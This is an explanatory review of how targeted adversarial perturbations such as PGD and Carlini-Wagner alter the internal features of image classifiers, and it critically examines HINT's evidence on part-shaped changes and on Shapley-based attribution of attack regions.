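# How targeted adversarial perturbations change the internal features of image classifiers, and how explanations of them are tested

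## Targeted attacks, internal features and faithful explanations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. A targeted adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture that an attacker computes to make the classifier output a wrong label the attacker has chosen. The original and changed pictures usually look the same to a person.

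Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the phenomenon in image classifiers. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The network then output "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Their method only pushed the image away from "panda"; nobody had asked for a gibbon.)

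Adversarial perturbations are known to make image classifiers output wrong labels, but how they do so inside the classifier is much less settled. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) still call the mechanism behind adversarial examples poorly understood. Researchers even disagree about whether what changes is a whole object, a few of its parts, or thousands of small quantities with no visible shape.

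### From pixels to logits

A convolutional network takes a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and outputs a new grid, with one number per filter at every position. This output is a feature map, and the numbers at one position form a vector of activations. Deeper layers produce coarser grids, and their activations respond to more specific content, progressing from lines and curves in early layers to heads or legs in late ones.

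The receptive field of a position is the set of pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional network, it grows from layer to layer because each filter combines neighbouring positions, and deep in the network the fields of neighbouring positions overlap. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let all patches exchange information, so influence can cross the whole picture. A position in a late feature map is therefore a poor guide to which pixels mattered. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) tested two transformer-type classifiers and found that at least one grid position outside the object's bounding box gave the object's class in about 90% of images. The figure dropped to between 36% and 38% when the object was covered, so much of the "background" evidence had come from the object.

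Most modern classifiers finish with global average pooling: they average the activation vectors over all positions and multiply the average by a table of weights. The result is one score per class, the logit, and a last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$ of $N$, $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant. Then

$$z_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c\big).$$

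The right-hand side expresses the image's logit as the mean of the logits that the same weights give at each position. On a 7-by-7 grid, an attack can raise the target's logit by 1 by adding 1 at all 49 positions or 49 at a single position. Both give the same final score, so we can't tell which occurred from the output alone.

Averaging across grid positions can also hide evidence for the correct class. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, Karjauv found that the network ResNet-50 correctly labelled 7.2% of images, while the correct class ranked first at one or more grid positions in 38.9%. The second test is looser, since any one position can pass it, but the result shows that a wrong label doesn't necessarily mean the features of the true class are missing.

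### How an attack computes the perturbation

Let $x$ be the image, $f(x)$ the label that the classifier outputs, $s$ the source class (the true one) and $t$ the target class. A targeted attack produces a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) = t \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

with every pixel of $x+\delta$ still in the valid range. An untargeted attack needs only $f(x+\delta) \neq s$. The size limit $\varepsilon$ stands in for invisibility, and its meaning depends on the norm $p$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change at any pixel, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. (An adversarial patch drops the demand for invisibility and alters one small region as strongly as the attacker likes.)

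Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Targeted attacks are better for studying internal features because the experimenter knows in advance which class's features to look for. However, the size of the change needed depends on the target. With one of their best methods on handwritten digits, the easiest target needed a mean $L_2$ change of 1.94, a random target 3.47 and the hardest 6.03.

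Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack under a maximum-change limit. Its targeted form repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is small when the network gives label $t$ a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel, and the minus sign moves the pixel the other way. Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest end of the allowed interval. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the untargeted form, which uses a plus sign and the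 true label to increase the true label's loss.

They also ran untargeted PGD from many random starting points around the same small image. The runs ended at very similar loss values, but the angles between the resulting perturbations were close to 90 degrees. So one image has many unrelated perturbations that work about equally well, and an explanation of one may not apply to the others.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, where PGD works within a fixed budget. It minimises

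$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. (The $L_2$ version squares the length.) The term $g$ is positive as long as some other class leads the target. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the term stops falling, and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. A binary search sets the constant $c$, which weighs success against size.

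PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack change images differently. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared several attacks and noted that a sign-based attack, like PGD, perturbs every pixel, while the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to produce uneven, sparser changes. A map of the changed pixels therefore partly reflects the attack algorithm and may not show what the network responds to.

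### A linear example

How can changes that nobody sees add up to a different label? Take a scorer with no hidden layers. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and sums the results, once for the target class and once for the source. The target's margin, its score minus the source's, is then $\sum_i w_i x_i$ plus a constant, where $w_i$ is the difference between the two weights at pixel $i$. Suppose that every $w_i$ is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and that each pixel may move by 0.03. The attacker raises the pixels where $w_i$ is positive and lowers the others. Each pixel adds 0.0003 to the margin, and together they add

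$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3.$$

A shift of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, too little to notice at any one pixel. If the source class's logit was 2 higher than the target's before the attack, the target's is now 1 higher, so the odds of target against source have grown about twentyfold ($e^3 \approx 20$).

Random noise of the same strength typically moves the margin by about 0.03, a hundredth as much as the attack does. Each pixel is equally likely to move up or down, so the contributions mostly cancel. The attack has a larger effect because the signs of its perturbation agree with the signs of the weights.

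Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this argument. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. A perturbation of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%. This is much larger than 0.03, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly black and white. The perturbation was the strongest possible within that limit, and people could not readily recognise anything related to 3s or 7s in it.

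Deep networks are not linear, so this shows that many weak changes *can* be enough, but not whether attacks on deep networks actually work this way. Some evidence suggests that the linear picture is approximately right. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its attacked version, on two small-image datasets, and the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way (correlation above 0.9).

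### Features as units or as directions

Unlike the linear scorer, which computes its score directly from the pixels, a deep network has many layers between the pixels and the score. Describing what an attack changes in those layers requires a notion of a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents.

Treating each unit (one channel of a feature map) as a feature is the simplest choice, but one unit can contribute to several concepts. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, scored how much each unit in a late layer of the network VGG-19 contributes to various concepts, and found that unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car". Their detector for birds also responded to car wheels. If an attack raises unit 199's activation, that alone does not show whether anything bird-like has appeared. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported finding no distinction between single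 high-level units and random mixtures of them.

Much later work therefore models a feature as a direction in activation space, that is, a particular pattern of activity across many units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the word "feature" for interpretable directions of this kind, since single units may not be interpretable. In the notation of Stevinson and colleagues, the activations of a layer are approximately

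$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly image $x$ activates it. If an attack shifts the activations by $\Delta h$, the product $v_j \cdot \Delta h$ measures the shift along feature $j$. The measurement is clean only when the directions are at right angles; under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, it also picks up changes in other features.

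Researchers usually have to estimate the directions. They can do this with a concept classifier, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to tell whether a position shows a given concept. A linear concept classifier computes $\sigma(\alpha \cdot h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the activation vector at position $i$ and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The learned weights $\alpha$ are therefore a direction. The classifier can be applied at each position of a feature map to mark where the activations resemble those of a concept such as birds.

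### Three descriptions of what changes

Suppose an attacker makes a network label a coffee mug "bird". If the whole-object description is right, the network's activations across the entire mug become those of a bird. A bird concept classifier should then respond across the whole mug, and the result should be roughly the same for any original object.

According to the part description, the attack alters only the places that already resemble part of a bird, and most of the mug is still represented as a mug. Wang and colleagues proposed this for certain images after attacking photographs with PGD and applying a bird classifier to the feature maps. In their coffee mug image, where most shapes are round, the classifier marked the only pointed shape. If they are right, where the change occurs should depend on the picture's contents, and shielding a few small places should make the attack fail or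 require a larger perturbation.

The third possibility is that many weak changes act together, as in the linear example but on a larger scale, without forming a visible shape. If so, shielding any one small region from the perturbation should weaken the attack only slightly, and magnifying the perturbation should reveal nothing that a person would call a beak or a wing.

These descriptions conflict only if they refer to the same stage of the network. A PGD perturbation by construction changes pixels across nearly the whole image, but late activations can still change mostly at one spot. Early layers may not represent whole objects. When Wang and colleagues trained a concept classifier for "mammal" on a shallow layer of VGG-19, its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.04, compared with about 0.8 for one trained on a deep layer. Asking whether a mug has turned into an animal makes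 little sense at a layer where animals can't yet be distinguished from other things.

The size of the disturbance also varies with depth. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of clean and attacked images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity fell from layer to layer and came close to 0.2 in the final layers of two networks under PGD. An experiment on one layer therefore doesn't establish what happens in the others.

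### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the evidence on where an attack acts takes the form of attributions: scores for how much each pixel, region or unit contributed to an output, often drawn as a heatmap over the image. The obvious way to get such a score is to remove one part and see how far the output moves, but this misleads when parts work together. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a part's contribution over all possible combinations of the others. For $n$ parts,

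$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[r(S\cup\{i\}) - r(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of parts that leaves out $i$, and $r(S)$ is the result with only the parts in $S$ present.

Suppose an attack changes two regions of the mug picture, the handle and the background. Changing only the handle raises the target's margin by 1, changing only the background raises it by 0, and changing both raises it by 3. If the handle is changed first, it adds 1 and the background then adds 2. In the other order, the background adds 0 and the handle then adds 3. Each region's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, so the background gets 1 even though changing it alone has no effect. The handle gets 2, and the two values sum to the full effect of 3.

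Sixteen regions have 65,536 subsets, and each additional region doubles the number, so researchers evaluate only a sample. The values also depend on the choice of $r$. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) apply the formula both to the logits and to the size of the perturbation that an attack needs. A region can matter for one and not the other without either value being wrong.

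An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network computes. It can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. For example, a heatmap of the attacked mug might highlight the handle, with the caption "the handle now looks like a beak". Most readers would find this plausible. To test it, we can restore the original pixels at the handle, leave the rest of the perturbation in place, and run the network again. If the network still outputs "bird", the change at the handle was not necessary for the wrong label, and the beak explanation is at best incomplete. If the label returns to "coffee mug", and restoring an equally large area elsewhere does not have that effect, the explanation passes the test.

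Heatmaps can be wrong because of how they are computed. The popular method Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse late feature map and enlarges them to the size of the image, which assumes that only the pixels underneath a position influence it. This is doubtful because a position's receptive field can extend beyond those pixels. *FAME* (2026) examines the assumption by computing which input pixels contribute to a single position. Heatmaps can also be manipulated. The method in *eXIAA* (2025) alters an image in a way that changes the explanation but barely affects the image's appearance or the network's confidence.

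## Evidence that attacks alter parts shaped like the target class

*HINT* claims that an attack works on parts that already resemble the target class. The evidence is largely maps that a bird classifier produced for attacked images. Wang and colleagues had built that classifier for another purpose. Their method searches for the neurons that contribute to a given concept, and explaining attacks was one of three further uses they tried. How they trained the classifier determines what the maps can show.

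### How HINT trains a concept classifier

HINT takes its concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, in which a husky is a canine, a canine is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The networks had learned only ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which are at the bottom of this hierarchy and don't include general categories such as "bird" or "mammal". Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks form these general concepts anyway.

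Training a concept classifier requires activation vectors that belong to the concept. HINT gets them from the network's own gradients, without anyone outlining objects by hand. For the concept "mammal", the input might be a photograph of a husky. The method computes how strongly the logit for "husky" depends on each activation at a chosen hidden layer. The main version averages this gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the photograph:

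$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial z_n},$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th noisy copy, $z_n$ its feature map and $f$ the logit. Each grid position now has one gradient value per neuron (HINT uses "neuron" for a channel of the feature map). The method takes the Euclidean length of these values, rescales the lengths to run from 0 to 1, and keeps every position that reaches 0.5. These positions are the "responsible regions", and the others count as background.

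A linear concept classifier with weights $\alpha$ then learns to separate the responsible regions of concept $e$ from the background and from the responsible regions of all other concepts. It assigns the score $L_e(r)$ to the activation vector $r$ at one position.

To rank the neurons, HINT estimates a Shapley value for each. The parts are now neurons, and the result is the output of the concept classifier. For neuron $d$,

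$$\phi_d=\frac{1}{M\,|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(L_e^{\langle S_i\cup d\rangle}(r)-L_e^{\langle S_i\rangle}(r)\big)\Big|.$$

$R$ is the collection of all regions, including the background, and each $S_i$ is a random set of other neurons. The method keeps the activations of the neurons inside the angle brackets, randomises the rest, and retrains the classifier.

The absolute value in this formula discards the sign, so a neuron whose activity counts against a concept can score as high as one whose activity counts for it. Two concepts can therefore be linked to the same neuron without sharing a feature. For example, HINT links unit 199 to both "bird" and "car", but according to the supplement, the unit is active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels.

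### Checking the neuron-concept links by locating objects

If the neurons with the highest Shapley values contribute to "animal", a classifier that uses only those neurons should still find animals. Wang and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They drew a box around whatever the "animal" classifier marked and counted it as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than 50% of the area the two boxes covered together. They also repeated the test with randomly chosen neurons.

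| Network | Best 10% of neurons | Random 10% | Best 80% | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

The ranking is clearly informative in ResNet-50 and Inception v3, where a random tenth of the neurons is nearly useless. The ranking makes much less difference in VGG-16.

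These percentages need a baseline, because bird photographs tend to have the bird near the middle. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) tests a baseline that involves no learning and places a round blob at the centre of every image. It boxes 59.7% of the CUB birds and 52.5% of ImageNet objects correctly, though these figures use the best possible cut-off for turning a map into a box, which raises the blob's scores somewhat. The best VGG-16 result in the table is only about 7 points higher. ResNet-50's 80.2% is far more convincing, but the later test on attacks used VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16.

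HINT also scored well against specialised localization methods, but that comparison is unreliable. For class activation mapping, an older method that projects the class weights back onto the last feature map, the HINT paper reports 34.4% on CUB with VGG-16. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* reports 71.1% for the same method with a VGG network, so the training and scoring procedure can affect the result more than the choice of method does.

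A concept classifier should also not respond when its concept is absent. The "mammal" classifier, run on a late layer of VGG-19, covered 76.4% of the reference region in photographs of mammals, compared with 8.8% for people and 3.6% for plants. This is reassuring, though saliency maps were used to choose both the reference regions and the classifier's training examples. Wang and colleagues give no such figures for the "bird" classifier on pictures without birds.

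### The attack experiment

Wang and colleagues attacked images of various classes, including a coffee mug with one pointed part, so that they would be classified as birds. In these images, the bird classifier marked details rather than whole objects.

They also attacked a photograph of a lion, this time using the "mammal" classifier as well. It highlighted most of the lion's face both before and after the attack. The network's output had changed to a bird, but much of its hidden activity still matched a mammal. This counts against the idea that an attack converts the whole object, but the evidence is limited because we don't know how the "mammal" classifier responds to real birds. Some neurons, including units 199 and 445, contribute to both concepts, and the published checks cover people and plants but not birds.

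Two pictures can't establish a general claim, so Wang and colleagues added a quantitative test:

1. They attacked 300 images of other categories so that VGG-19 would label them as birds.
2. They ran the bird classifier over the attacked images and collected the regions it marked. On visual inspection, most of these regions contained pointed shapes.
3. They trained a new classifier on those regions alone, so that its idea of a "bird" came entirely from attacked pictures of other things.
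4. They used the new classifier to locate birds in real photographs. It succeeded in 64.3% of cases, against 70.1% for the original bird classifier.

They took the small gap as confirmation that HINT had captured the adversarial bird features and that some attacks may work by altering shapes similar to those of the target class.

The description does not give the perturbation's size limit, the hidden layer, the target bird species, or the number and source of the real bird photographs. Without the number of photographs, it is unclear whether a gap of 5.8 points is more than chance. If the photographs came from CUB, the relevant baseline would be the centre blob's 59.7%, and the new classifier would be less than 5 points above it.

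Wang and colleagues were also cautious about the claim. In the conference version of the paper, they make it in a figure caption, with the words "may imply" and "some kind of adversarial attacks". They do not mention the 300-image test in the section on applications. The instructions on their code page cover the concept classifiers, the Shapley values and the localization, but not the attacks.

### Is the idea plausible?

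Independent evidence suggests that ordinary convolutional networks depend on small shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. When they cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up local shapes but preserves texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its original accuracy, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and 76% for people. When they smoothed away texture and left the edges, the conventionally trained network kept 80%.

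Burgert and colleagues studied unattacked images, so their results don't show directly how attacks work. If a network recognises birds partly by beaks and wingtips, an attack meant to make it classify a mug as a bird could plausibly start by altering a pointed part of the mug. But a network that depends on local shape in ordinary photographs can also have other sensitivities that only an attacker would exploit.

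### A circular step in the 300-image test

The original bird classifier picked the regions used to train the new classifier, so the new classifier would likely resemble the original, whatever the attacked images contained.

An extreme case makes this clear. Suppose that the activation vectors are pure random noise, Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, with no mugs or points behind them. We mark every vector for which $\alpha \cdot r$ exceeds some cut-off $c$, where $\alpha$ is the direction of the original bird classifier. The average difference between marked and unmarked vectors is then

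$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \alpha\cdot r > c]-\mathbb{E}[r \mid \alpha\cdot r \le c] = k\,\alpha,\qquad k>0.$$

The two groups have the same average in every direction perpendicular to $\alpha$, so the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to separate them will point along $\alpha$. Training on noise thus reproduces the bird classifier's direction, and with a suitable cut-off the new classifier would locate real birds equally well.

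Real activations are not Gaussian noise, and the paper does not specify which regions served as negative examples, so the copying may have been less exact than this. The test could also have failed if the bird direction in attacked images always came with some other large change that real birds lack, because the new classifier might have learned that change instead and missed the real birds. The score of 64.3% is mild evidence that this did not happen. It is some evidence of how bird-like the activations were, but it is not evidence about pointed shapes.

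### Why late layers must resemble the target

Even without the circular step, looking for target-like activations in a successful attack is a problem. The network outputs the target class because its last layers computed a high score for that class, so some activations near the output must resemble those for the target, however the attack changed the pixels.

In a network that ends in global average pooling, a successful attack must produce a bright spot somewhere on a map of the target class's gain over the source class. The image's logits are averages over grid positions, so the target's lead over the source is too. If an attack raises that lead from $-2$ to above 0, the average gain across positions is more than 2, so at least one position must gain more than 2. The bright spot will lie over some part of the picture, and if that happens to be the pointed part of a mug, it is easy to conclude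 that the attack turned it into a beak.

VGG-19 has fully connected layers in place of this average, so the guarantee is weaker there. An attack could in principle exploit those layers while leaving little in the earlier feature maps that a bird classifier would recognise. HINT's training procedure makes this less likely. It selects the regions where bird-species logits respond most strongly to the activations, and PGD follows gradients of the same kind of logit, so the classifier and the attack both depend on what raises a bird score.

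In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) show that an attack can produce target-like activity without any matching content in the image. They attacked each ImageNet validation image towards its ten least likely classes, producing 500,000 attacked images. For each neuron in a late layer of VGG-16, they looked at the real and attacked images that activated it most. Neuron 147 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. Among attacked images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network now labelled as birds, but not to photographs of actual birds.

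They also measured how far each attacked image's late activations were from those of real images of its target class. In VGG-16, this distance averaged 0.73 times the usual distance between the original and target classes, so the activations had moved towards the target.

Dong and colleagues found that the attacked images that excited a given neuron tended to have nothing visible in common. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that attacks need a part shaped like the target, but it doesn't rule out HINT's narrower claim about certain images. The researchers weren't looking for small pointed details, and they too judged the images by eye.

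*Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a forum post, follows an attack that makes a classifier built on the vision transformer CLIP label a lemon as a tomato. A linear classifier for the concept "ovaloid" at first responded to the lemon's late-layer activations but stopped during the attack, even though the small perturbation had not made the lemon round. The "ovaloid" classifier may have learned to detect lemons as much as ovals, since its training pictures were all fruit and vegetables. Either way, a change in the output of a classifier named after a shape is not evidence that the attack altered that shape. Some components of a perturbation match no visual concept.

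### What the bird classifier marks without an attack

The bird classifier's response to car wheels, mentioned earlier, is the only false alarm on an unattacked image that Wang and colleagues describe. If the classifier responds to round wheels on an ordinary car, its response to a pointed part of an attacked mug may have nothing to do with the pointed shape.

The size of the marked area is no better as evidence. Wang and colleagues note that classifiers for broad concepts such as "whole" tend to mark entire objects, while those for narrower concepts mark distinctive parts, such as eyes and heads. The bird classifier may therefore mark only a small area even on a real bird. A small marked area on the attacked mug could mean that the attack changed one part, or that it changed much of the mug and the classifier responded only to the most distinctive part.

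Location is also uncertain, because HINT does much of its VGG-19 analysis at a layer where each grid position has a receptive field of 188 by 188 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A bright spot over the mug's pointed part could result from changes to pixels almost anywhere in the picture.

The attack may also have concentrated on the pointed part of the mug because that part helps the network recognise a mug, a reason unrelated to birds. Xu and colleagues distinguish perturbations that mainly promote the target label from those that mainly suppress the true one, and relate both to the image regions most distinctive for a class.

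### Recent studies and missing controls

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 300-image test. The closest is an illustration by Karjauv, who used 20 steps of PGD to make a network label one image a sombrero. Karjauv recorded the top class at every grid position after each step. The attack changed the top class at some positions to "sombrero" until they outweighed the correct ones in the average. This fits the view that an attack can succeed without changing the top class at every position on the object. Karjauv did not examine whether the changed positions contained anything shaped like a hat.

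*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) compares concepts in airplane pictures before and after attacks that make a classifier label them as birds. The concept "airplane" shifted only slightly, while "body" and "sky" shifted more. Unlike an airplane, which has many pointed parts, sky has none. This is only indirect evidence because the comparison uses concept words rather than shapes.

Several fairly cheap experiments could separate HINT's explanation from the alternatives:

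| Control | Expected if bird-like shapes matter | Expected if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Run the bird classifier on each image before the attack | A faint response at the places that later become bright | No relation between the two maps |
| Mix the marked regions with random regions of equal size, and have people judge them without knowing which is which | More points in the marked regions | Similar numbers of points |
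| Attack the same image towards other classes, including round objects | The bright area moves to parts that resemble each target | The bright area stays put, or moves without regard to shape |
| Train the new classifier on regions that the bird classifier marks in unattacked pictures without birds | Worse localization of real birds than 64.3% | Similar localization |
| Keep the perturbation off the pointed parts | The attack fails or needs a larger perturbation | Little change |

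The first control would have taken almost no work. The figure in the conference version shows the "mammal" classifier on both the original and attacked images, but it shows the "bird" classifier only on attacked images and real birds, so readers cannot see what the bird classifier marked on the mug before the attack.

Comparing several target classes matters because attacks aimed at one class tend to shift activations in similar directions across images. If "bird" is the only target, this shared shift is hard to tell apart from a response to bird-like parts.

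The most direct test is to keep the perturbation off the pointed parts, because this interferes with the attack itself. The experimenter sets the perturbation to zero inside a chosen area at every PGD step and finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the attack still succeeds. Any restriction makes an attack somewhat harder, so the experimenter must compare this $\varepsilon$ with those for other protected areas of the same size and similar importance for the original label. Recording the bird map again also helps. Because of the large receptive fields, the map may stay bright over the pointed part even when no pixel there has changed, and in that case the brightness came from the surrounding pixels.

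## Which image regions carry the attack

One way to test whether part of an image matters to an attack is to keep the perturbation off that part and measure how much larger it must become elsewhere. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *HINT*) did this for square regions of photographs. *HINT* includes no such measurement for the pointed parts of mugs. The work by Wang and colleagues and several attacks restricted to chosen regions give a fair idea of where attacks act, but much less of an idea why they act there.

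### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

The simplest map of an attack shows how much each pixel changed. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) compared average maps for several attacks with where objects usually appear, and concluded that most attacks search the whole image regardless of its content. But these maps don't show which changes affect the network. PGD changes most pixels by similar amounts, however sensitive the network is to each.

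For example, suppose that half of the pixels in the linear scorer from earlier, region A, have weights of size 0.02, and the other half, region B, have weights of size 0.01. A sign-based attack moves every pixel equally far, so A contributes twice as much as B to the target's lead, even though the size map is flat. An attack that minimises the $L_2$ norm moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the pixels in A move twice as far as those in B, and A contributes four times as much.

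When one region is shielded from change, the size of the smallest perturbation that still succeeds depends on the weights of the unshielded pixels. If size means the largest change to any pixel, it is inversely proportional to the sum of the absolute values of these weights. If size means the $L_2$ norm, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Shielded region | Smallest maximum change grows by a factor of | Smallest $L_2$ change grows by a factor of |
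|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.24 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.12 |

Both attacks depend more on A, but only the $L_2$ attack shows this in the sizes of its changes.

### Importance as a saving in attack cost

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to deep networks. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and defined $\text{cost}(S)$ as the size of the perturbation that an attack produces when it may change only the regions in $S$. The importance of region $i$ is its Shapley value for this cost, which averages the saving $\text{cost}(S)-\text{cost}(S\cup\{i\})$ from opening the region. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order. With this sign, a positive value means that opening the region makes the attack cheaper.)

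An attack that isn't allowed to change any region can't succeed, so the empty set of regions has no finite cost. To get around this, Wang and colleagues enlarged each image by a sixth in width and height and let the attack change the added area. Each set of regions needs its own attack, so they evaluated only a sample of the sets.

The effect of closing each region is measured with a new attack, so the perturbation can adapt to the closure. Erasing part of a finished perturbation is a different test because the remaining changes stay as they were.

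If the attack always found the smallest perturbation, no region could have a negative value. Letting the attack change another region leaves all the earlier options available, so the smallest perturbation can't get larger. The published heatmaps nevertheless contain negative regions, which Wang and colleagues interpret as regions that increase the size of the perturbation needed. The negative values more likely come from the sampling, or from an attack that balances perturbation size against success and does not reach the exact minimum.

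The experiments covered three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and photographs of faces, birds, dogs and everyday objects. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack for $L_2$ and, for the maximum-change limit, the basic iterative method, a sign-based relative of PGD. To compare two maps, they rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and took the smaller and larger of the two values at each region. The similarity score is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1.

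The importance maps of the two attacks overlapped more than their size maps did in all 12 combinations of network and dataset (0.68 to 0.76, compared with 0.47 to 0.67). In one photograph of a girl, the sign-based attack changed the whole picture about evenly, but the important regions were mainly on the face.

This fits the linear example, where two attacks can distribute their changes differently and still depend on the same regions. But the agreement is moderate, and two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would overlap by about 0.5. Rescaling also stretches small differences in a nearly flat size map to the full range, which may exaggerate the disagreement between the size maps. Each average comes from only 10 samples.

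Wang and colleagues also cropped every image to the box around its object, for both training and testing. The object therefore fills much of each picture, and two maps can agree partly because both highlight the middle. This design can't show how much an attack on an ordinary photograph depends on the object's surroundings.

It also cannot show whether the important regions depend on the target, because each image had only one target. In one picture of a bird, the head and neck were important. The target for the bird dataset was another bird species, the common yellowthroat. An attack could concentrate on the head because it resembles the target's head or because it helps to identify the source species.

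### How perturbed pixels work together

Importance maps treat each region separately. To study cooperation, Wang and colleagues took a finished $L_2$ perturbation and measured the target's lead with only some of its pixels left in place:

$$z(S)=g_t(x+\delta_S)-g_s(x+\delta_S).$$

Here $g_t$ and $g_s$ are the logits of the target and source classes, and $\delta_S$ is the perturbation with every pixel outside $S$ set to zero. Each pixel $i$ has a Shapley value $\phi_i$ for this lead. They then treated the whole group $S$ as a single player, computed its value $\phi'_S$ in the new game, and defined the interaction as

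$$I[S]=\phi'_S-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

They read a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

The formula doesn't quite support that reading. Suppose an attack changes pixels A, B and C. Changing A and B together raises the target's lead by 2, changing either one alone does nothing, and C has no effect. The Shapley values of A, B and C are then 1, 1 and 0. Treated as a single player, A and B get 2, so their interaction is $2-(1+1)=0$, even though they work only as a pair. Now suppose instead that the lead rises by 6, but only if all three pixels change. Each pixel then gets 2 and the merged pair gets 3, so the interaction is $3-4=-1$, which would count as conflict even though the pixels cooperate.

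The paper describes $\phi_i$ as the reward when pixel $i$ contributes independently, but the printed formulas and the pseudocode both leave the other pixels in $S$ available. Computing $\phi_i$ with those pixels absent would give the first pair the expected interaction of 2. As defined, a large $|I[S]|$ means that merging the pixels changes their share of the credit, not necessarily that they work mainly with one another.

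Wang and colleagues used $|I[S]|$ to group pixels into "perturbation components". They began with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and considered groups of four neighbouring blocks. They merged a group if its interaction exceeded a threshold, set so that 20% of the candidates passed in the first round and 50% in later rounds. They continued merging until each component reached a size of 64.

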